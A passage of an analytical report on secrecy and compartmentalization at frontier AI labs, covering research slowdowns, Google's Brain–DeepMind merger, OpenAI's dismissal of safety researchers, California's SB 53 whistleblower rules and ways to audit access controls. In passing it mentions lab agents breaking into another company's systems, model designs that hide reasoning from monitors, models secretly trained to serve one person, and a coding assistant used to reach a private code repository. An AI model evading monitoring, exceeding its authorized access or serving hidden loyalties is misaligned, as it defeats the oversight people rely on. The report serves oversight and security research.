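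Restrictions also leave fewer people to catch mistakes. Some bugs in training code don't stop the run but make the finished model slightly worse. If each person who works with the code has a 2 percent chance of noticing such a bug, a compartment of 12 people will find it 22 percent of the time, and a group of 200 will find it 98 percent. The real difference is probably smaller, because most people never look closely at code that seems to work. A compartment can recover some of the loss by admitting one or two careful reviewers.

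New employees learn a lab's methods largely by reading about old experiments and talking to the people who ran them. Compartmentalization limits them to a fraction of that material, and they may not know what else exists. This matters most at a company hiring quickly. But rapid growth also disrupts communication by itself, as Gizmodo notes of OpenAI, so complaints about poor communication at such a company may have little to do with secrecy.

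### Five gains that never combine

The largest loss may come from improvements that never end up in the same model. As an illustration, suppose that five teams each find a technique that makes training 10 percent more efficient, so that the same chips do 10 percent more useful work. If the gains multiply, a model that uses all five techniques is 61 percent more efficient:

1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.61

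A siloed team that can use only its own technique gets a 10 percent efficiency gain. A training run that would otherwise cost $100 million would cost about $91 million with that technique and about $62 million with all five.

If algorithms improve roughly threefold each year, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report, the four missing techniques amount to about four months of progress. That is comparable to the whole lead DeepSeek estimated for the best closed models. A lab that failed to combine its gains could therefore lose about as much progress as a competitor would gain by stealing everything that kept the lab ahead.

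Real gains seldom multiply this neatly. A model normally needs only one optimizer for each weight, so if two teams each invent a better optimizer, only one of the two gains may be usable. With four usable gains instead of five, the total falls to 46 percent. If all five work together but each one after the first keeps only half its benefit, the total is 34 percent. Silos make these conflicts harder to find, because someone has to run the techniques together to learn which ones interfere.

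### Google Brain and DeepMind

Google had two large AI research groups for nine years. It bought DeepMind, a London company led by Demis Hassabis, for about $500 million in 2014 and gave it considerable independence. Google Brain, led by Jeff Dean, worked from Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California.

Google Brain and DeepMind had different cultures. According to a press account quoted in the newsletter essay *Google*, Brain did more commercially practical work, such as software that completes sentences in Gmail. A former senior engineer recalled that Dean "let people do their thing", while DeepMind "felt like an army, highly efficient under a single general."

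DeepMind built the large language models Gopher and Chinchilla, while researchers at Google, many of them at Brain, built LaMDA and PaLM. In March 2022 DeepMind reported, from its work on Chinchilla, that most large models had too many weights for the amount of text they learned from, and that developers should use about 20 tokens of text per weight. About a week later Google announced PaLM, which had 540 billion weights and had trained on 780 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per weight. Under DeepMind's rule, Google would have gotten a better model from the same computation by using about a quarter as many weights and nearly four times as much text.

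The PaLM team must have chosen the model's size well before DeepMind's paper appeared. It is unclear whether DeepMind had shared the result earlier, or whether the team had other reasons to want a very large model. Either way, Alphabet paid for an enormous training run that DeepMind, one of its own labs, had reason to think used too large a model for the amount of training text. PaLM 2, which Google announced in May 2023, was smaller and was trained on more text.

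The groups also duplicated software. DeepMind wrote Haiku, a library for building neural networks, and Brain wrote Flax, which did much the same job on the same Google framework. Haiku's public documentation has recommended Flax for new projects since July 2023.

By then the two groups had merged. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 led Google to declare a "code red" because it feared for its search business. On April 20, 2023, Google combined Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind, with Hassabis in charge, and made Dean its chief scientist. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as an effort to speed up progress and keep Google from falling behind.

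Google could then put both groups' researchers and computing power into one model family, Gemini. The former engineer quoted in *Google* said the merger restored a sense of purpose. Google released the first Gemini models in December 2023, less than eight months after the merger.

### Secrecy or separate management

Hassabis explained the merger by saying that even Google "didn't have enough compute" for two frontier projects and that having two groups was becoming complicated (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*). His explanation does not mention secrecy.

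Dividing the chips could have delayed research considerably. Better algorithms had been halving the computation needed about every eight months, so a project with half of Google's available chips was roughly eight months behind where a single project with all of them would have been, even if its researchers knew everything the other group knew.

Management also seems to have caused the duplication of software, since both libraries were public and Brain's engineers could read Haiku just as DeepMind's could read Flax. The groups still maintained both libraries until a single organization had reason to choose between them. PaLM is a less clear case because DeepMind's result was private until the paper appeared, and sharing it earlier might have changed the model's design.

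Most of the documented harm to research therefore seems to have come from separate management, though the evidence is not enough to estimate a percentage. Giving both groups access to every repository would not have decided which model got the chips. Google's example may not predict how compartments would affect research at another lab, because compartments that share a research director and a computing budget could avoid Google's main problem.

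Brain and DeepMind were also very productive while they were apart. Hassabis told Fortune that something like 90 percent of the modern AI industry rests on technology or discoveries from the two groups. Even if he exaggerated, their separation did not stop them from having important ideas. The separation seems to have hurt most when Google needed to combine those ideas and concentrate its chips to build one very large model.

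Whether the merger contributed to Gemini's later success is harder to judge. According to Creative Collaboration's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots* (2026), Hassabis said on a podcast in April 2026 that the lab moved faster because it combined Brain's computing resources with DeepMind's research culture and worked more like a startup. He knows the lab's history better than any outsider, but he ran the merged organization and had an interest in its reputation.

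The best evidence for his view is Gemini 3, which Fortune says outperformed every rival and prompted OpenAI to declare a code red of its own in late 2025. Lichtenberg points to Alphabet's share price, which rose about 65 percent by the end of that year. But share prices depend on much besides how a research lab is organized, and Google had made other changes since 2023. Co-founder Sergey Brin had returned to work on Gemini as a programmer, and in February 2025 he recommended that employees work 60-hour weeks.

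The merger also had costs. In June 2024 Bloomberg Businessweek interviewed about two dozen Google employees. PYMNTS's *Google Reportedly Moving DeepMind From Research to AI Products* reports that some researchers resented guidelines they felt management had imposed on them, and that two sources described growing fatigue. Competition for influence continued within the merged organization. A source in *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* said some leaders in London lost influence over Gemini's technical direction when Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior DeepMind executive, moved from London to Mountain View to become chief AI architect.

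By August 2026, Fortune was reporting stalled models and missed deadlines at the same merged lab, and an anonymous engineer described "a big internal debacle". The merger probably made a single well-funded Gemini project possible, but it can't by itself explain both the success of Gemini 3 and the trouble that followed within a year. The project's results also depended on the lab's later decisions.

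### Lost speed at OpenAI

OpenAI's tents, which restrict a project's details to cleared staff, are a more direct test of secrecy's effects because OpenAI created them for security. According to SiliconANGLE, the Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the tents had made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development. One person told the newspaper that "you either had everything or nothing." The article does not say whether that person was an employee.

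An engineer without access to a restricted project would have had to solve a problem again or wait for someone with access to help. OpenAI later loosened the access rule, which suggests that the company also found it too restrictive. The reporting contains no figures for missed deadlines or repeated experiments, and OpenAI's rapid growth would probably have made it harder for teams to work together even without the restrictions.

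Tenting also did not prevent OpenAI from producing o1. A small tented group can work quickly if its members already have the knowledge they need, and may even benefit from fewer interruptions. Tenting then mostly hurts people outside the group, who can't use its methods until it finishes. Something similar could happen at Meta, which has closed its Superintelligence Lab's building to other employees, but the Financial Times report on the building covered who could enter and not how the restriction affected employees' work.

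The Astra lockdown paused reinforcement learning for two weeks, which is one of the few definite figures for time lost to security at a frontier lab. But that time was lost to containing models, not to hiding techniques from colleagues, which slows work for as long as the compartment exists rather than for a limited period.

Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, thinks labs will generally refuse to accept such trade-offs. In an X post quoted by AsiaOne, he wrote that competition is so tense that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even to protect themselves from America's greatest adversaries.

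OpenAI did not answer DePue directly. When asked about similar concerns among employees, spokesperson Elana Widmann said the company invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. She added that its recent actions showed the security program "identifying risks and responding decisively."

OpenAI gave up speed during the lockdown and reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work that August, which is evidence against the strongest version of DePue's claim. However, both came after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems. DePue's claim is more plausible when applied to protecting techniques. Managers notice a late model immediately, but they may discover a theft years later, as Google did with Linwei Ding's first uploads, or never. A lab whose executives respond mainly to visible losses will tend to choose speed even when security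 would be worth more.

If every frontier lab slowed down by 10 percent to protect its secrets, their order would stay the same, but a lab that did so alone would fall behind unless its restrictions prevented thefts that would have hurt its position more. DePue's argument therefore depends partly on how often secrets leak, which nobody outside the labs knows.

### Estimates of the slowdown

Nobody seems to have published an estimate, based on measurements or surveys, of how much compartments slow research at an AI lab. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, listed the cost of protecting algorithmic secrets among their open research questions. They suggested studying which kinds of research need which access, and how much secure rooms for classified work slow the US government's own projects. Volkov and colleagues gave a very wide range for how much productivity an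 auditor loses in such a room, which mostly reflects how uncertain informed people are.

RAND's framework ranks the burdens of security but doesn't quantify them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the first two security levels to be a minimal burden and the third to impose noticeable constraints. At the fourth, people in the most privileged jobs must take holidays and rotate out of their duties so that their replacements might notice misuse, and each rotation takes an experienced person away from the work. At the fifth, staff may have to live at or beside the facility, and the rules allow no exceptions even when critical systems fail. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also expect strict protection of insights to disrupt work more than strict protection of weights, because it has to cover conversations and documents across the company.

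Whether compartments are worth having depends heavily on how much they slow the lab. Suppose a lab is four months ahead of its nearest competitor and would keep that lead without compartments. If compartments slow it by 20 percent, it loses a fifth of a month of its lead every month, and the whole lead in 20 months. A leak that gave the competitor everything would erase the same four months at once. The compartments are then worth having only if they prevent at least one such leak every 20 months. If they slow the lab by 5 percent, preventing one every 80 months, or nearly seven years, is enough.

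A lab could estimate how much compartments slow its research by introducing them in some teams a few months before others and comparing the two groups. Approval records would show how long people waited for access, and someone with access to all the logs could count the repeated experiments. These estimates would still be too low because they would leave out the combinations of different teams' work that nobody tried.

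### What selective sharing recovers

The main reply to these concerns is that a lab can choose an option between open access and sealed teams, sharing a technique's benefit widely but its details with only a few people. RAND's example of Dr. Chen's summary shows how this might work, but it does not measure how much time such sharing saves.

Suppose each of the five 10 percent gains puts a lab one step ahead of a competitor and, as before, each person who knows a secret has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking it in a year. The lab keeps a step only while its model uses the technique behind it and that technique stays secret. The table compares three ways of organizing the same teams.

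| Who knows the five techniques | Techniques in the model | Average lead after six months | Average lead after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people know all five | 5 | 3.0 steps | 0.7 steps |
| Each technique has its own 200 people | 1 | 0.9 steps | 0.7 steps |
| Each technique has 200 people, and the same 50 are in every group | 5 | 4.5 steps | 3.4 steps |

After six months, the open lab is well ahead of the fully siloed one, because it started with five steps and most likely nothing has leaked. By two years it has lost that advantage because more of its people could leak. The lab with 50 integrators, who know all five techniques and combine them in one model, does best at both dates because it uses every technique and loses only one to a typical leak.

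The table somewhat overstates how well the integrators would do, because it assumes that 50 people can combine the techniques as well as 1,000 could and that no spy targets them. If approvals and extra work slowed them so much that only three of the five gains reached the model, their lead after six months would be 2.7 steps, slightly less than the open lab's. Selective sharing therefore works only if the integrators have enough time and authority to combine the techniques.

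Everyone outside the group of integrators can still use the techniques in packaged form. To reduce duplication, a lab can have someone with wide access compare teams' planned experiments. If two plans overlap, that person can tell both teams and arrange for one to share its result, without giving either team access to the other's full log.

A compartment's owner can speed up approvals by whitelisting routine facts, such as a model's final score, and saving careful review for settings and code. For a difficult bug, the owner could admit an outside expert for a few days, although one more person would then know the secret.

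Unplanned discoveries are much harder to recover. A researcher can request a summary only after realizing another team might have something useful. Someone who happens to read about a colleague's failed experiment may see why it failed, or recognize the same problem in a different part of the model. Integrators can make some of these connections, but 50 people with deadlines will not read everything 1,000 people might have come across.

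## What siloing does to safety work and internal oversight

Someone who reads another team's experiment log may notice a danger as well as a useful idea. Compartmentalization reduces the number of people who can read these logs, and it may exclude safety researchers who look for dangerous behavior, directors who are supposed to supervise the company, and employees who would report a serious problem if they knew about it.

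### What compartments can hide

A safety researcher can test a finished model without knowing how colleagues built it, but tests can miss behavior that appears only in real use. Knowing the design helps the researcher decide what to look for. In the case of OpenAI's Astra, the concern was the design. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that an article published that September said Astra's design improved its performance but made its reasoning steps less visible to humans. Safety staff read those steps to see what a model is planning, so a summary that mentioned only the better performance would have left out what they most needed to know.

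OpenAI seems to have given some safety staff access to this work. Tomek Korbak, whom the company later fired, had investigated why Astra-class models had become harder to monitor, according to the open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. He would almost certainly have had to learn something about the models' design to do that.

Siloing makes directors depend more on what managers choose to tell them. Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board when the company released ChatGPT in 2022, said in a 2024 podcast interview that the board had learned of the release on Twitter. OpenAI had treated ChatGPT as a minor research preview, so need-to-know rules were probably not the reason. But a manager who preferred not to tell the board about a project would find that easier if the company already had a rule against discussing it.

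Access to information does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter by members of Congress that cites The New York Times. According to the letter, two OpenAI employees warned executives, months before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, that it was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Sharing information more widely inside the company would not have helped in this case, because the executives already had the warning.

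A more far-reaching objection is that compartments concentrate knowledge in a few leaders. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists concentration of power within labs among the risks of using powerful models internally without outside oversight. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes the mechanism. Someone trying to seize power has usually needed many people to cooperate, and any of them could refuse. AI systems that did the same work would remove that check. The paper warns about a small group having sole use of the most capable models, and about secret loyalties, in which someone trains a model to serve one person while it appears to serve everyone.

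Compartments could make a secret loyalty harder to find, because fewer people could read the training code and data. Other security controls, such as requiring two people to approve every change to the training code, make it harder for a single executive or engineer to create one. A lab worried about secret loyalties should therefore be very strict about who can change the code and somewhat more generous about who can read it.

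Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later advised the White House, disagree about much of AI regulation but jointly argued in a 2024 Time article for more transparency from AI labs. They wanted labs to disclose major new capabilities when they first observe them, the goals they train models to follow, and their reasons for thinking a model is safe. They also wanted protection for whistleblowers. A lab could do all of this without publishing a training recipe.

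*AI 2027* (2025), a fictional scenario by Kokotajlo and four colleagues, describes a leading lab where only a small group knows the full abilities of the newest model. The group includes the lab's leaders, some government officials and a number of Chinese spies, so a foreign government knows more about the model than most of the lab's own employees do. The worry behind this fiction is reasonable. Siloing can keep out safety researchers more effectively than spies, because researchers usually accept being refused access while spies work hard to get it.

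### The October 2026 dismissals

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine it. Wang was a program manager on the safety team, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

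OpenAI's inquiry reportedly began with the September article about Astra's design, which the company treated as a possible leak. Free Press Journal, summarizing The Wall Street Journal, reports that security staff called the three into meetings that month and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. The company suspected them of passing details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research. It reportedly found they had used disappearing messages with him. Many people use that setting for ordinary privacy, but it also prevents either side from easily showing later what the messages contained.

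Sinkewicz (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* that the Journal's sources alleged the three researchers had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. OpenAI said publicly only that they had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. It later told NPR, for *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), that each had violated its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

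The researchers deny sharing confidential information with outsiders. They also deny being the source of the September article, which they say undermined their own efforts to get labs to agree on limits for designs that are hard to monitor. Each has described a different accusation:

- Korbak says that OpenAI told him, without giving details or putting anything in writing, that he was fired for the way he communicated with METR. Talking to METR was his job. The letter says that OpenAI was still developing its rules for the investigation while he was working on it.
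- Balesni says that OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organizations, implying that he had leaked its intellectual property. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. The letter says that he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
- Wang says that the stated reason was her access to an executive's email. She had received it for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department did not. The executive's messages appeared in her own inbox, and when she opened a sensitive one by accident, she reported it within minutes.

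If Wang's account is right, an expiry date on her access would have prevented the incident. Korbak and Balesni describe a different weakness. OpenAI had asked them to work with outsiders on sensitive matters but, according to the letter, had not settled what the two could tell the outsiders. OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke clear policies.

NPR reports that OpenAI had let both METR and Redwood Research examine internal records of the break-in. OpenAI had therefore authorized some contact between its staff and Redwood. But Astra was not involved in the break-in, so permission to discuss the break-in would not have covered Astra's design.

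Outsiders still do not know what information the three allegedly shared, whether it would have helped a competitor, or which rules they allegedly broke. No one has publicly identified the source of the September article. Twenty House Democrats, who called the three "apparent whistleblowers", asked OpenAI on October 29 what they had shared, with whom, and why it was grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups.

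OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had both worked on safety, for alleged leaks. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that it was unclear what they had leaked. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

A company that explains such a dismissal in detail may have to reveal the secret it is trying to protect, but it could show the evidence to a few independent directors or a mediator bound by confidentiality. Otherwise, its remaining staff have to guess what is allowed. The three researchers say that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. This is hard to verify from outside, but fear would be a natural response to seeing colleagues lose their jobs for reasons the company won't specify. OpenAI said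 it agreed with the researchers' recommendations, one of which was to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations.

### Reading in the people who check

A need-to-know policy can give safety staff access, because someone who has to judge whether a model is dangerous needs to know about anything in its training that could make it so. A lab can include a safety researcher in each compartment by default and require the compartment's owner to justify any exception to someone outside the project.

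The main objection to giving anyone access to every compartment is that each additional reader could leak information, and a spy would find a job with that access very attractive. The alleged bugging of OpenAI's conference room is a reminder that someone with a legitimate job can be the threat.

In the earlier illustration, 50 people know all five parts of a recipe, and the whole recipe has a 9.6 percent chance of leaking within two years. The table shows estimates of how much different arrangements would add to that risk.

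| Arrangement | What the checkers could miss | Chance that the whole recipe leaks |
|---|---|---|
| No additional access | Anything nobody tells them | 9.6% |
| 30 safety researchers can read all five parts | Little, if they have time to read it | 14.9% |
| Six different safety researchers are assigned to each part | Dangers that arise when parts are combined | 9.6% |
| Five overseers see a list of every compartment but no content | Anything the list describes badly | 9.6% |
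| Ten outside evaluators can read all five parts | Projects the lab does not mention | 11.4% |

Giving the whole safety team standing access to everything is the simplest arrangement and adds the most risk. Assigning different researchers to each part raises the chance that a particular part leaks only from 33 to 34 percent, but it divides the safety team in the same way as everyone else. Two techniques that look harmless separately may together make a model hard to monitor, and nobody on the team would know about both. The lab could add two senior safety researchers who can read all five parts, which would raise the chance of losing the whole recipe only to 10 percent.

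These figures assume that safety researchers leak at the same rate as everyone else. They could leak more, because their work puts them in contact with outside experts, or less, if they are more careful than most. The October dismissals do not settle the question, since nobody has publicly established that a leak took place.

An oversight list would give a few directors or senior safety staff the codename, owner and general purpose of every compartment. US law has a similar arrangement for secret military programs, which the defense secretary normally reports to congressional committees. The secretary can limit especially sensitive information to each committee's chair and its senior member from the other party. A lab's board could likewise let two directors know about every compartment, even if the other directors do not.

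At the same leak rate, the list itself would have a 1 percent chance of leaking within two years. It would contain no techniques, but a spy could use it to choose whom to target. The list's usefulness to overseers depends on what owners write in it. If an entry called Astra's design "an efficiency improvement," a director would not learn about the loss of visible reasoning. Owners should therefore answer a few fixed questions in each entry, such as whether the project makes a model harder to monitor or gives it dangerous new skills. The overseers also need the right to be read in when an answer worries them, because they can't do much about a project if they know only that it exists.

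Outside evaluators do not depend on the lab for promotion, and they may notice weaknesses that its staff have stopped seeing. Charnock and colleagues cite David Rein, a METR researcher who spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. They propose that labs publish general summaries of how they use models internally, and give more sensitive details to regulators and to trusted outsiders under confidentiality agreements. These details would include how much of the training pipeline humans review and roughly how many employees can use each internal model.

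A confidentiality agreement does not protect the evaluator's own computers, and an organization that examines several labs may hold secrets from all of them. Charnock and colleagues also warn that a description of a lab's safeguards could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, evade them. Evaluators can reduce these risks by reading sensitive documents only on the lab's equipment and by asking for design details only when a test result gives them a reason to. But if the agreement lets the lab decide what evaluators may publish, the public may never learn what they found. One remedy is to let the lab remove technical details from a report but not conclusions.

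### What California protects

Employees who think a lab has ignored a danger may want to tell someone outside it. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former AI lab employees argued in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that ordinary whistleblower protections were inadequate because they focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them did not involve breaking the law. They accepted that employees who speak out should still protect trade secrets.

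California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly answers that complaint. It prohibits frontier developers from punishing certain employees for disclosing information about serious dangers, or from using contracts or policies to stop them. The protection depends on who makes the disclosure, what it concerns and who receives it:

- The employee's job must involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.
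- The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- The employee must tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or fix the problem.

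A safety researcher who gives the attorney general a confidential document about such a danger can therefore be protected. This part of the law does not protect a researcher who sends it to Redwood Research, METR or a newspaper, because none of them is on the list. A right to disclose confidential information to outsiders would be of little use to the three OpenAI researchers, who deny having done so. SB 53 might help them if they could show that OpenAI fired them for warnings they gave inside the company. OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway for legitimate reasons.

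Compartments make it harder to meet the conditions for whistleblower protection under SB 53. An optimizer engineer may be one of 12 people who know that a new technique hides a model's reasoning, but the law may not protect the engineer, whose job does not involve managing safety risks. A safety researcher outside the compartment has the right kind of job but may not know enough to describe a specific danger. Giving safety staff access to compartments therefore also makes whistleblower protection more useful.

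The engineer has weaker protection under other laws. California's general whistleblower law covers reports of illegal conduct, but it exempts employers' actions against employees who violate trade-secret confidentiality. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives people immunity from trade-secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. That immunity does not by itself prevent an employer from firing them.

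SB 53 also requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers. The developer must update the employee who made the report every month on its investigation. It must also tell its officers and directors about the reports at least once a quarter, excluding any officer or director whom a report accuses. The board can therefore learn about dangers even if a project leader is unwilling to brief it.

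Anonymity is hard to preserve in a small compartment. If only 12 people know a technique, a report describing it must have come from one of them, and access records may narrow the list further. A lab can have an outside lawyer receive the reports and pass on only a description of the danger, without details that would identify the writer. The lawyer should be given access to the compartment before anyone needs to make a report, because the compartment's owner would know from a later request for access that someone inside had complained.

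## Judging whether a lab's compartments work

It is much easier to find out who can access a compartment than whether its secrets have leaked. An internal or external assessor should therefore start by comparing the lab's access systems with its written rules.

### What an assessor can measure

For each compartment, the assessor compares the authorization list with the accounts that can open any of the compartment's material, and with the logs of who opened that material in the past 90 days. A lab can usually remove access that has gone unused for that long without slowing anyone's work.

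Transfers are a good test of whether the access lists stay accurate. The assessor can measure how many days each person who changed teams in the past year kept their old access. The assessor also needs to know how many people can open several compartments.

These counts don't measure whether someone could get around a boundary, but the lab can test this by putting a harmless decoy file in the compartment and giving a test team an ordinary employee's account. The testers might search old versions of the code, submit a job that copies files, question the AI assistant or ask a colleague. They succeed if they obtain the decoy, so they don't need to read a real secret. If only one or two executives know about the test, the lab also learns whether its security staff notice the intrusion.

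### A lab that passes on paper

Suppose a lab has 2,000 employees and five compartments. Each compartment has an owner, a codename and an authorization list, and every member has signed an agreement. The table compares the lab's own report with an assessor's findings, using ALPINE as the sample compartment.

| Measure (invented figures) | The lab's report | The assessor's findings |
|---|---|---|
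| People who can open ALPINE material | 60 | 340 |
| People who opened it in the past 90 days | Not measured | 45, of whom 9 were not on the list |
| Time to remove old access after a transfer, across the lab | Median of one day | One day for 45 people, 40 days for another 5 |
| People who can open all five compartments | 8 | 31 |
| Attempts to cross ALPINE's boundary | No known incidents | Testers got the decoy in 6 of 10 attempts, and staff noticed 2 of the 6 |

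At this lab, 280 people who are not on ALPINE's list can open some of its material, though someone who read only the lab's documents would approve the compartment. A careless setting lets 210 of them see ALPINE's experiment results on a shared dashboard. Another 40 are administrators, and 30 have temporary exceptions that nobody ended. Closing the dashboard to people outside ALPINE would take an afternoon and leave 70 unlisted people with access.

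The median removal time is accurate but misleading. The five slow removals account for 200 of the 245 days that people kept access they no longer needed. The lab also left 23 administrators out of its count of people who can open everything. At the 0.1 percent yearly leak rate used earlier, including them raises the estimated chance of losing the whole recipe within two years from 1.6 to 6 percent.

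Even if all ten attempts had failed, the assessor could be 95 percent confident only that fewer than 26 percent of such attempts would succeed, assuming the ten were a fair sample of what attackers try. Real attackers look for the weakest route, so their success rate could be higher.

These figures are better for tracking one lab over time than for comparing two. A lab with 100 tiny compartments will report shorter lists than a lab with five large ones, even if each of its engineers belongs to 30 of them. Short lists can also leave out many people who learned about a project informally. A simple check is to ask a random sample of employees outside ALPINE what they think the project does. If most of them know, the list undercounts the people who could leak the idea.

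The counts also don't measure how trustworthy the people on the list are. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) judges that the commercial background checks most technology companies use are insufficient against insider threats, and suggests that government clearances, or something like them, could improve compartmentalization. An assessor should at least ask how the lab vets the few people who can open everything.

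### The experts RAND consulted

No lab has published an audit like this one, so outsiders rely heavily on expert opinion. The most systematic collection is RAND's 2026 study, for which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 specialists. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten contributed separately. Participants filled in worksheets before the workshop. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each, and later sought comments on a draft from the participants and from attendees of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

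Most of the specialists worked in security. The study lists four under security engineering, four under security leadership, and three each under hardware security and human intelligence, but only one under AI research and one under AI safety. The group therefore knew a lot about how secrets get stolen but included few people who would have to do research inside the compartments.

The study identifies 44 routes of attack in nine categories. RAND's earlier study of model weights supplied 38 of them. The six new ones mostly reflect how easily people can see, hear or remember an insight:

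- watching or listening from outside the building
- watching or listening from inside it
- reading someone's screen over their shoulder
- drawing an insight out of an employee in conversation
- getting it from a former employee
- poisoning training data so that a model later gives insights away.

For each route, the experts judged whether each of RAND's five classes of attacker could use it and whether defenses could reduce the risk. The researchers combined these yes-or-no answers into scores on a five-point scale, then compared the attackers' scores with the defenses' scores to find security levels that were too weak or too strong. For example, if 18 of the 20 experts thought a criminal group could bribe an employee but only six thought the proposed defenses would help much, the gap would be a reason to strengthen that security level.

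A score built from yes-or-no answers measures how many experts agreed, not how often an attack would work. If all 20 experts thought a route was feasible, it would get the top score even if each expected it to fail 49 times out of 50. Readers cannot check how close the agreement was because the appendix the study cites for the full scores contains no scores.

The experts strongly agreed that protecting insights requires compartments, and that insiders and human intelligence are among the main risks. They largely agreed about the two lowest security levels. They disagreed about costly physical measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms. Most of those from the intelligence world considered these essential, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money.

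The sharpest disagreement was over measures that would slow research. Both sides generally accepted that strict security was needed and that it had this drawback. They disagreed about whether the benefit to a particular organization justified the slowdown. That depends on how much the organization's insights are worth and how often they would otherwise leak, and the study does not try to estimate either.

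The experts' agreement is a good reason to include compartments in a security plan, but it does not show how many leaks compartments prevent. The experts judged types of attack and defense, not any lab's actual systems. People trained in the same security traditions may also share mistaken assumptions, so 20 similar answers from them are weaker evidence than 20 from people with unrelated experience. Labs could produce better evidence by pooling their records of leaks and comparing teams with and without compartments.

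The ratings may also be out of date, because a small group of attackers can probably do more now than the experts assumed. More than a year after the workshop, a few security researchers reached OpenAI's monorepo through an employee's coding assistant.

### Verdicts and ratings from outside

In June 2024, Aschenbrenner wrote in *Situational Awareness* that the leading labs had "basically no background-checking, silo'ing, controls" and compared their security to that of random startups. These harsh criticisms still influence the debate. He had worked at OpenAI, but he overgeneralized about the other labs. Amodei had described Anthropic's compartments a year earlier. Aschenbrenner thought Google DeepMind might have the best security of any lab, yet DeepMind had placed itself at level 0 on its own 0-to-4 scale for protecting weights.

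The other verdict came from Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies and had investigated the labs in coordination with the State Department. Its founders told The Washington Times (2024) that insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other labs had described minimal security and a cavalier attitude to safety, including staff working on their laptops in a nearby Starbucks. To protect its sources, Gladstone would not link any problem to a particular lab, so readers cannot tell whether most of the complaints were about one lab or several. The State Department said the assessment did not necessarily represent the government's views.

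DeepMind told the newspaper that it took security seriously, while OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond. OpenAI has disputed many of Aschenbrenner's claims, but its statement about restricted repositories dates from November 2026 and does not refute a verdict from 2024, because OpenAI could have added the restrictions in between.

Only one later rating seems to score secrets separately from weights. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) assessed both as background for the fictional scenario *AI 2027*. It defines a company as reaching a given level for secrets if the company has a 95 percent chance of keeping that level's attackers from taking more than one kilobyte (about 170 words) of the ten most important kilobytes from the past month.

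Dean estimated that about 1,000 employees at the leading American companies had broad access to insights and could probably reproduce secrets from memory. He thought a relatively amateur attempt might succeed, such as a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner. RAND's amateur class has a budget of $1,000, so the bribe belongs in the second class, but a lab where it worked would still have very weak security. Dean put the security of model weights at startups such as OpenAI and Anthropic at the second level and thought Google's might be at the third.

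These estimates date from April 2025 and come from one forecaster, who drew partly on anonymous polls at security workshops. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, published three months later, rated Google lower. It judged that no company met the third level for weights, the lowest level that should stop insiders. Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement.

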